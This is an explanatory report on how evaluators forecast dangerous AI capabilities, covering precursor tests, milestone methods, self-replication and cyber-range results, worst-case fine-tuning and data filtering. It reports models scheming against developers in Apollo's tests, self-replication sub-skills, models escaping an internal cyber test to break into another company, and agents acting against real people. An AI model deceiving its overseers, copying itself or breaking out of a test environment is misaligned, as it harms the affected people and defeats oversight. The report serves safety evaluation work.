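Evaluators cannot always test a dangerous ability directly. A full test may be too risky to run, or the model may succeed so rarely that hundreds of attempts would produce no successes. Evaluators often use precursor tests instead, which measure component skills and should give warning before the full ability appears. They still have to infer the full ability from the component results, but they do not have to guess how joint training would change each skill, because all the skills are measured in one finished model.

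If a task always requires a certain step, and a model manages that step in 5% of attempts, it can complete the task in at most 5% of attempts under the same conditions. A low score on a necessary component is therefore evidence that the model lacks the full ability. This reasoning fails if the test is harder than the step it represents, or if the model can do the task without that step. A high score doesn't show that the model has the other components or can combine them.

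### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares precursor tests for scheming with later, direct tests of it. A model schemes when it deceives or works against its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal. In May 2024, Apollo built precursor tests in which a model had to reason about itself or keep track of what someone else knew. It used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024, it released direct tests, which give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users want something else, and record what it does.

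For the comparison, Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test. Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the easier versions gave more hints.

The precursor tests had a correlation of 0.816 with a public index of general capability. The scheming tests had a correlation of 0.412, which was not statistically significant. General capability therefore accounts for about 67% of the variation in the precursor scores and 17% in the scheming scores (the squares of the correlations). If general capability were all that the two sets of tests had in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.34, and the precursor scores would explain only 11% of the variation in the scheming scores. Apollo did find that linear predictions from one set to the other were poor, though the easy versions predicted each other better than the medium or hard versions did.

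Apollo also looked for useful warning thresholds, such as a rule that no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming. It tested every pairing of ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs rarely missed a scheming model, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85, for example) that hardly any model could have crossed it. Many of the pairs that would have given real warning missed scheming models. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

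The hard precursor tests were the least useful. For precursor tests to give early warning, models should score higher on them than on the scheming tests. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo's explanation is that the hard versions usually depended on one unexpected insight, which even very capable models missed without a hint. Those models scored zero on a supposed component of scheming but above zero on scheming itself. Liu and colleagues saw a similar reversal during pretraining, when models reached the accuracy threshold on some composite tasks before they reached it on one of the component tasks.

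The scheming tests also have a weakness, because they measure both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to do so, and tests of component skills cannot predict the inclination. Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. On the other hand, the comparison had the benefit of hindsight, since an evaluator in May 2024 could not have known that the easy versions would predict best. Apollo recommends that evaluators try to measure the ability of interest directly before they build a precursor test.

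### Multiplying the stages of a long task

Another approach is to estimate the success rate of a whole task from its stages. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the model at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

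P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Testing a task's milestones separately saves many runs. A model that completes a task once in 10,000 attempts takes about 10,000 full runs, on average, to succeed once. If the task has four milestones and the model passes each in 10% of attempts, ten runs per milestone, or 40 in total, will produce an average of one success at each.

Each probability is conditional on the previous milestone, so the formula does not need the stages to be fully independent, as the simple product rule does. It does assume that the prepared starting point resembles the one the model would reach by itself, and that every success follows the planned route. These invented examples, each with four stages, show how far the result can be off:

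| What the stage tests miss | Success rate on each stage test | Product | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early choice decides all four stages | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Another route works in 20% of the runs that fail on the planned one | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| The model's own untidy work lowers success on the last three stages to 60% | 80% | 41% | 17% |

In the top row, the model picks a good approach in one run out of ten and passes all four stages. In the other nine runs, it fails all four. Testing each stage in fresh runs therefore gives a pass rate of 10% per stage. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.01%, far below the actual 10% chance of passing all four, because it treats the stages as independent when they all depend on the same choice of approach.

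*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten harmless multi-step tasks that models could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times from each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a full run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. When they graded only the final answer, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated success. The multiplication therefore worked well, and the errors came from runs that succeeded without passing every milestone in order. The researchers expect larger errors on complex real-world tasks because they chose highly sequential tasks,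 which favor the method.

Phuong and colleagues proposed another way to estimate a model's success rate on tasks it cannot complete even in stages. At each step, an expert goes down a ranked list of the model's suggestions and takes the first one that seems likely to help. Taking suggestion number *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/[i(i + 1)]. This factor is one half even when the top suggestion is right, so a model that could do a ten-step task perfectly would get an estimate of about 0.1%. In Højmark's experiments, these estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true rates.

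### When a model fails every stage

Models may fail every attempt at every stage of a task. Phuong and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each of four milestones, and both models failed every time. The researchers put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what the same 40 failures imply about a model that can keep trying. The failures do not rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every stage, because a model with that rate would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time. Suppose evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing all four stages. If each failure sends the model back to the start, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages, or 185 with a computer-assisted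 proof. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten attempts, because the model then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row.

Even these limits rest on the assumptions that the model follows a single fixed route and that its success rates are no higher in real use than from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that stage tests check neither assumption, and Højmark's results give reason to doubt both.

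Evaluators still make estimates of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often attackers would succeed at each step of a cyberattack with help from a model that can reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Evaluators must therefore make another inference, from a benchmark task to a different kind of task, before they combine the steps.

### Self-replication and laboratory work

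The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench in 2025 to track whether models can copy themselves to other computers without human help. The benchmark divides this ability into tasks in four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access to it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access. AISI stresses that the tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would require a model to do them in sequence without being noticed. It thought models at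 that time were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment. These results predate the large gains of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current models.

An average over components can hide how close a model is to the full ability. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of two early stages and 25% of the time on each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but the product of the four rates is only about 6%. If the later stages improve to 60%, the average rises to 78% and the product to 32%. Evaluators who want an early warning should therefore track the weakest necessary stages separately.

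AISI found a similar gap in biology. By 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to produce a complete design. Studies of people using AI show the same pattern. AISI reports that non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as a group with only the internet. But *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage laboratory task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a moderate effect. Still, gains in protocol writing were not enough to predict success in the laboratory.

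### Single tasks and full attacks in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers the best comparison between component skills and the combined ability, because evaluators can run complete attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. AISI also uses narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering.

No model could complete AISI's expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average. The narrow tasks therefore provided as much as a year's warning of this ability.

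However, evaluators could not have predicted the success rate from the component tests. If the model had a 73% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it would complete all of them 0.004% of the time. It actually succeeded 30% of the time, which corresponds to about 96% per step, presumably because most steps were easier than an expert-level task. To forecast the result, evaluators would have needed a test that matched the difficulty of each step.

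Narrow tasks did rank models in roughly the right order. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on a set of expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, while GPT-5.4 never completed it. The reversed order of the top two means little with so few attempts.

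Soon afterwards, the narrow tasks became too easy to show further progress, but the full ranges could still show it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview passed the six longest narrow tasks every time, although each would take a human expert at least eight hours. The same version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in three of ten.

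Narrow tasks can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on a cyber range called The Last Ones it matched only a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because there were few ranges. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

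### A jump that single tasks did not show

The security company Irregular tests models on single-skill tasks, multi-stage scenarios, and real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 single-skill tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 98% on attacking simulated networks, 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 56% on avoiding detection. If a scenario needed one task of each kind, the product rule would predict about 50% success, but the model averaged 28% on the multi-stage scenarios. The comparison is rough because the scenarios may need more steps or harder ones, but Irregular observed that the model did worse when it had to stay consistent over a long task.

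The next model did much better on whole scenarios. The table combines results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers AISI's hardest range so far:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks solved at least once | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Multi-stage scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
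| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Zero Energy range | Failed in every attempt | Succeeded in every completed run |

Irregular considers GPT-6 Astra stronger on all three of its sets of tests, including the single-skill tasks. The first row does not show this gain in component skills because the number of tasks solved at least once had already reached its maximum with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not show the coming jump. Average success rates might have shown more, especially on avoiding detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol still had much room to improve.

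GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, completed Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The result probably overstates what the public version could do to a real company, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start.

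### When to test the whole

Component tests give early warning when the full task requires the skill, the test is no harder than the task, and models still have room to improve their test scores. AISI's expert-level tasks met these conditions in 2025. The warning comes late, or not at all, when the test requires an insight that the full task does not, as the hard versions of Apollo's tests did, or when the model completes the task using a method that the evaluators left out.

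Evaluators need to measure performance on the whole task directly once models pass most of the component tests, or when nobody can list the stages in advance. AISI had not planted any route through Zero Energy, and the models found ways in that its designers had not intended, so milestones based on an expected route could have missed the successful attacks.

Full tests can be dangerous themselves. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from an internal cyber test and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including live monitoring and tighter limits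 on internet access. A fully realistic test of self-replication would allow the self-replication that evaluators want to prevent, so component tests and closed simulations will probably remain the main evidence about this ability.

A failed full test is also weak evidence of safety by itself. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, at the same 97.5% confidence level. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, and a month later AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it. The earlier version got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so its failure did not show how well it could attack the industrial controls that came later. Evaluators could have tested those stages separately by starting the model past the point where it got stuck. If it had passed, they would have known that it might need to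 improve at only one kind of step to complete the whole attack.

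## Specialist versions, filtered training and forecasts in safety assessment

Component tests measure what a finished model can do as it stands. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know what it could do after further training. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them. One way to find out is to train a specialist version of the model in a dangerous skill and test it.

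If the specialist succeeds, anyone with similar data and methods could probably train the same starting model to have that ability. The joint model may still lack it, since training on other skills can interfere. If the specialist fails, the training may have been too weak, or the skill may depend on simpler ones that the data didn't teach, as in the 16-bit problem that no network learned from composite examples alone. The danger may also come from a combination of skills that only a joint model would have.

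Let S(T) be a model's score on a dangerous task after training procedure T. The worst case is the highest score that any procedure could produce, so a developer who tries *n* procedures learns only that

worst case ≥ max[S(T₁), …, S(Tₙ)]

Each new attempt can raise this lower limit, but no number of failures turns it into an upper limit.

Real attackers, however, cannot use every procedure. If a developer has better methods and data and more computing power than any likely attacker, and its specialist model still fails, an attacker will probably fail too. A strong, well-funded attempt by the developer might therefore give a practical upper estimate of what attackers could achieve.

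### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, a strong reinforcement learning system and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

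For biology, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could browse. The gains therefore partly reflected abilities that the model already had. The specialist beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. The two did about equally well on a set of external tests.

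The cybersecurity version trained on 264 hacking puzzles and barely improved. On professional-level puzzles, its gain was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with cybersecurity. A model with better general skills might have succeeded after the same specialist training, and by 2026 models were completing much harder simulated attacks. The estimate therefore applies only to the starting model that OpenAI tested.

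According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither specialist had reached the "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Wallace and colleagues took some steps to rule out weak training as the explanation. In cybersecurity, they also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible actions at each step, but neither added more than four percentage points. They list reasons they might still have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. They did not try further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional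 puzzles at least once if given 367 attempts at each, so an attacker who can retry unnoticed could do much better than with a single attempt.

The upper estimate is reasonable for an attacker with similar methods soon after release. It becomes less reliable over time, because methods improve and the published weights remain available. It also covers only one skill at a time, since neither version specialized in both subjects.

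*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that every leading company should test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. It says that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was limited evidence that the company had followed through. The gpt-oss study is one public example of such a test. A further difficulty, raised in a comment on the essay, is that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people later build better software around it.

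A safety margin could allow for such improvements, but nobody knows how large it should be. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy said researchers did not yet understand how different capabilities relate to one another or how much fine-tuning and similar methods would add. It asked for work on reliable upper bounds on capabilities within a given budget.

### Bottleneck assessments

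Developers also try to show that a model lacks a capability an attacker would need. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls this a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a barrier to severe harm, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and evaluators test whether the model removes it. They often compare the model's performance with that of human experts. If the model falls well short, the developer can argue that the barrier remains. If the model overcomes every barrier the experts identified, the developer may add safeguards or simulate a larger part of the attack.

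The report recommends testing versions with few refusals, possibly with extra fine-tuning in the dangerous skill. It also advises developers to allow for better techniques and to treat results as valid for a limited time. These steps address the danger of weak training, but they do not help if the experts have chosen the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that fails to think of new biological threats might still help an attacker in some other way.

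An attacker can also combine several models, each of which fails the assessed task alone, and this limitation matters more for separately trained skills. Suppose an attack needs a plan and a working implementation. One model produces a good plan in 90% of attempts and a good implementation in 10%, while another has the opposite strengths. By the product rule, each completes the attack 9% of the time. If the attacker assigns each step to the better model, the success rate is 81%, without any joint training. Testing each specialist on the separate steps would reveal this danger, which tests on the complete attack would miss.

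### Training a model without one skill

Instead of training a specialist, a developer can train a model on everything except the data for one skill, then compare it with a model trained on all the data. In the notation for three skills, leaving out skill A measures

S(ABC) − S(BC) = [S(A) − S(0)] + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(A,B,C)

The specialist's gain is only the first term on the right. The other terms are A's interactions with B, with C and with both together. Leaving A out of training gives the total of these terms but not the size of each, and it also tests whether the ability would appear without any data aimed at it.

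A small effect is harder to interpret. If textbooks and research papers each contain enough to teach a skill, removing either one changes nothing, and the model fails to learn the skill only when both are removed. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss in biology performance compared with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two models may differ in other ways, and half the data may have been enough.

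O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed much more. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but could be relevant to weapons. They had to discard many of the questions because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

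When they had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense. In this experiment, the rest of the training data did not make up for the missing text.

But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. They did well on questions about the contents of a biology paper's abstract when they were given the abstract. A developer who tests a filtered model without a search tool could underestimate what it can do with one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also search for the information directly, so the model may add little.

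Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, made it harder for the models to use the supplied abstracts. It failed when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the models on biothreat text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text.

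### What else goes missing

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology, the closest subject, and not at all in more distant ones.

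The effect grew with scale. An ordinary training run could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When document filtering was used instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Small amounts of leftover text can evidently teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Training data meant to cover everything except skill A may therefore contain more of A than the developer intended.

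A filtered model can also acquire part of the missing skill from related data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data and by 0.071 without viral proteins.

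Larger models trained only on non-viral proteins thus achieved about 36% of the improvement on viral proteins, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%), and 99% of the improvement on non-viral proteins. It would have been wrong to forecast that the filtered model would not improve on viruses at all, or that it would improve as much as the full model. Most of the measured loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

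### How cheaply the skill returns

Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing data turns it into a specialist that already had all the other skills. The amount of fine-tuning this takes indicates how close the model was to the missing ability.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards. However, 305 million tokens is just 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already has suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100 in computing. The data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues say their datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to obtain.

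Restoring the protein models was also cheap. Retraining the largest one to regain its performance on viral sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing. The retraining made its predictions for other proteins slightly worse, but this loss was much smaller than the gain for viruses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that deliberately made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it matched the medical loss of an unfiltered model:

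| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

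Unlearning here is a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal representation of medicine. Suppression during pretraining worked much better, and at the largest size it took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. But that fine-tuning used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. The largest suppressed model also did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model trained with filtering alone, though it lost much less there than in medicine. Suppression is also a poor way to measure what the other skills can do without medicine, because it trains the model against medicine instead of only leaving it out.

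Matching the loss did not fully restore the ability. Even after further fine-tuning, the two largest suppressed models did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone. Counting the tokens needed to recover the loss may therefore make an attack look easier than it is.

Results differ on whether recovery becomes harder as models grow. Larger filtered models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger fraction of their pretraining data in the protein experiments. One likely reason is that the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger language models trained on more text. A developer who plans to publish a large model cannot safely extrapolate from either pattern.

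Filtering is thus better evidence of what a model can do as released than of what it could do after others modify it. If a model trained without data on a skill fails a test of that skill, the rest of its data was not enough to produce the ability under those conditions. But if a small amount of fine-tuning produces the ability, a safety assessment of the published weights should treat it as nearly present.

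### Forecasts in safety policies

Developers have to make some safety decisions before there is a model to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often screen planned training runs by compute, expected improvements in methods and the types of data. If they expect a large advance, they may study possible threats, change the training data or plan closer monitoring. During training, they can watch perplexity and benchmark scores for unusual jumps. Some developers have begun to break difficult tasks into component skills to get earlier warning. But the Forum says nobody can yet reliably infer real-world abilities from benchmark improvements, and that projections should be "treated with caution and as indicative only".

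Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in 2025, agree to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Estimates from specialist versions of a model or from smaller models could support such a forecast, but so could expert surveys.

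Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centers on a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, and provides for external review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, the roadmap and reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what the company says about itself. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because outsiders cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

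In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a forecast of this kind. One threshold in its policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

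The two statements are compatible because one describes a single model and the other describes the expected course of research. Anthropic would have waited if its policy had relied only on tests of the newest model. It cited overall progress rather than a calculation from component skills, so its decision does not show that such calculations work.

### Making skills improve together

Forecasting would be easier if skills improved gradually and at similar rates. A proposal called grouped loss tries to achieve this by changing what training minimizes. The developer divides the training examples into groups by skill, such as arithmetic and poetry. If ℓ_g is the average loss on group *g*, training minimizes

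L = Σ ℓ_g²

Squaring the losses gives the weakest skills more influence. Suppose the loss is 3 on arithmetic and 1 on poetry. Lowering the arithmetic loss by 0.1 reduces L by 0.59, while the same improvement in poetry reduces it by 0.19. Training therefore favors arithmetic over poetry while the arithmetic loss is higher. If all the groups improved together, a test of one skill would also indicate roughly how much the others had improved.

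But the developer has to choose the groups and cannot create one for an ability nobody has foreseen. A variant forms groups automatically from examples that push the model's weights in similar directions, though there is no obvious way to decide how many groups to use. Some kinds of text are also inherently harder to predict, so their loss would stay high however skilled the model became, and the formula would keep giving them extra weight.

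The main objection to the proposal is that transfer between skills could make a new ability appear suddenly even if every group improves smoothly. Defenders reply that, by a version of the product rule, success at a combined task should rise only a little more sharply than success at its parts. But that rule failed badly for separately learned digit operations, so the ability to combine two skills could still appear suddenly.

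Reweighting the data could also change which abilities develop. Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that models learned to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt only when the training data had certain properties, such as many rare categories and items that appeared in clusters. A developer who evened out the data might prevent this ability from forming and conclude that the model was safe to publish. Someone else might restore the ability with a little ordinary training, much as fine-tuning restored the filtered models' missing knowledge.
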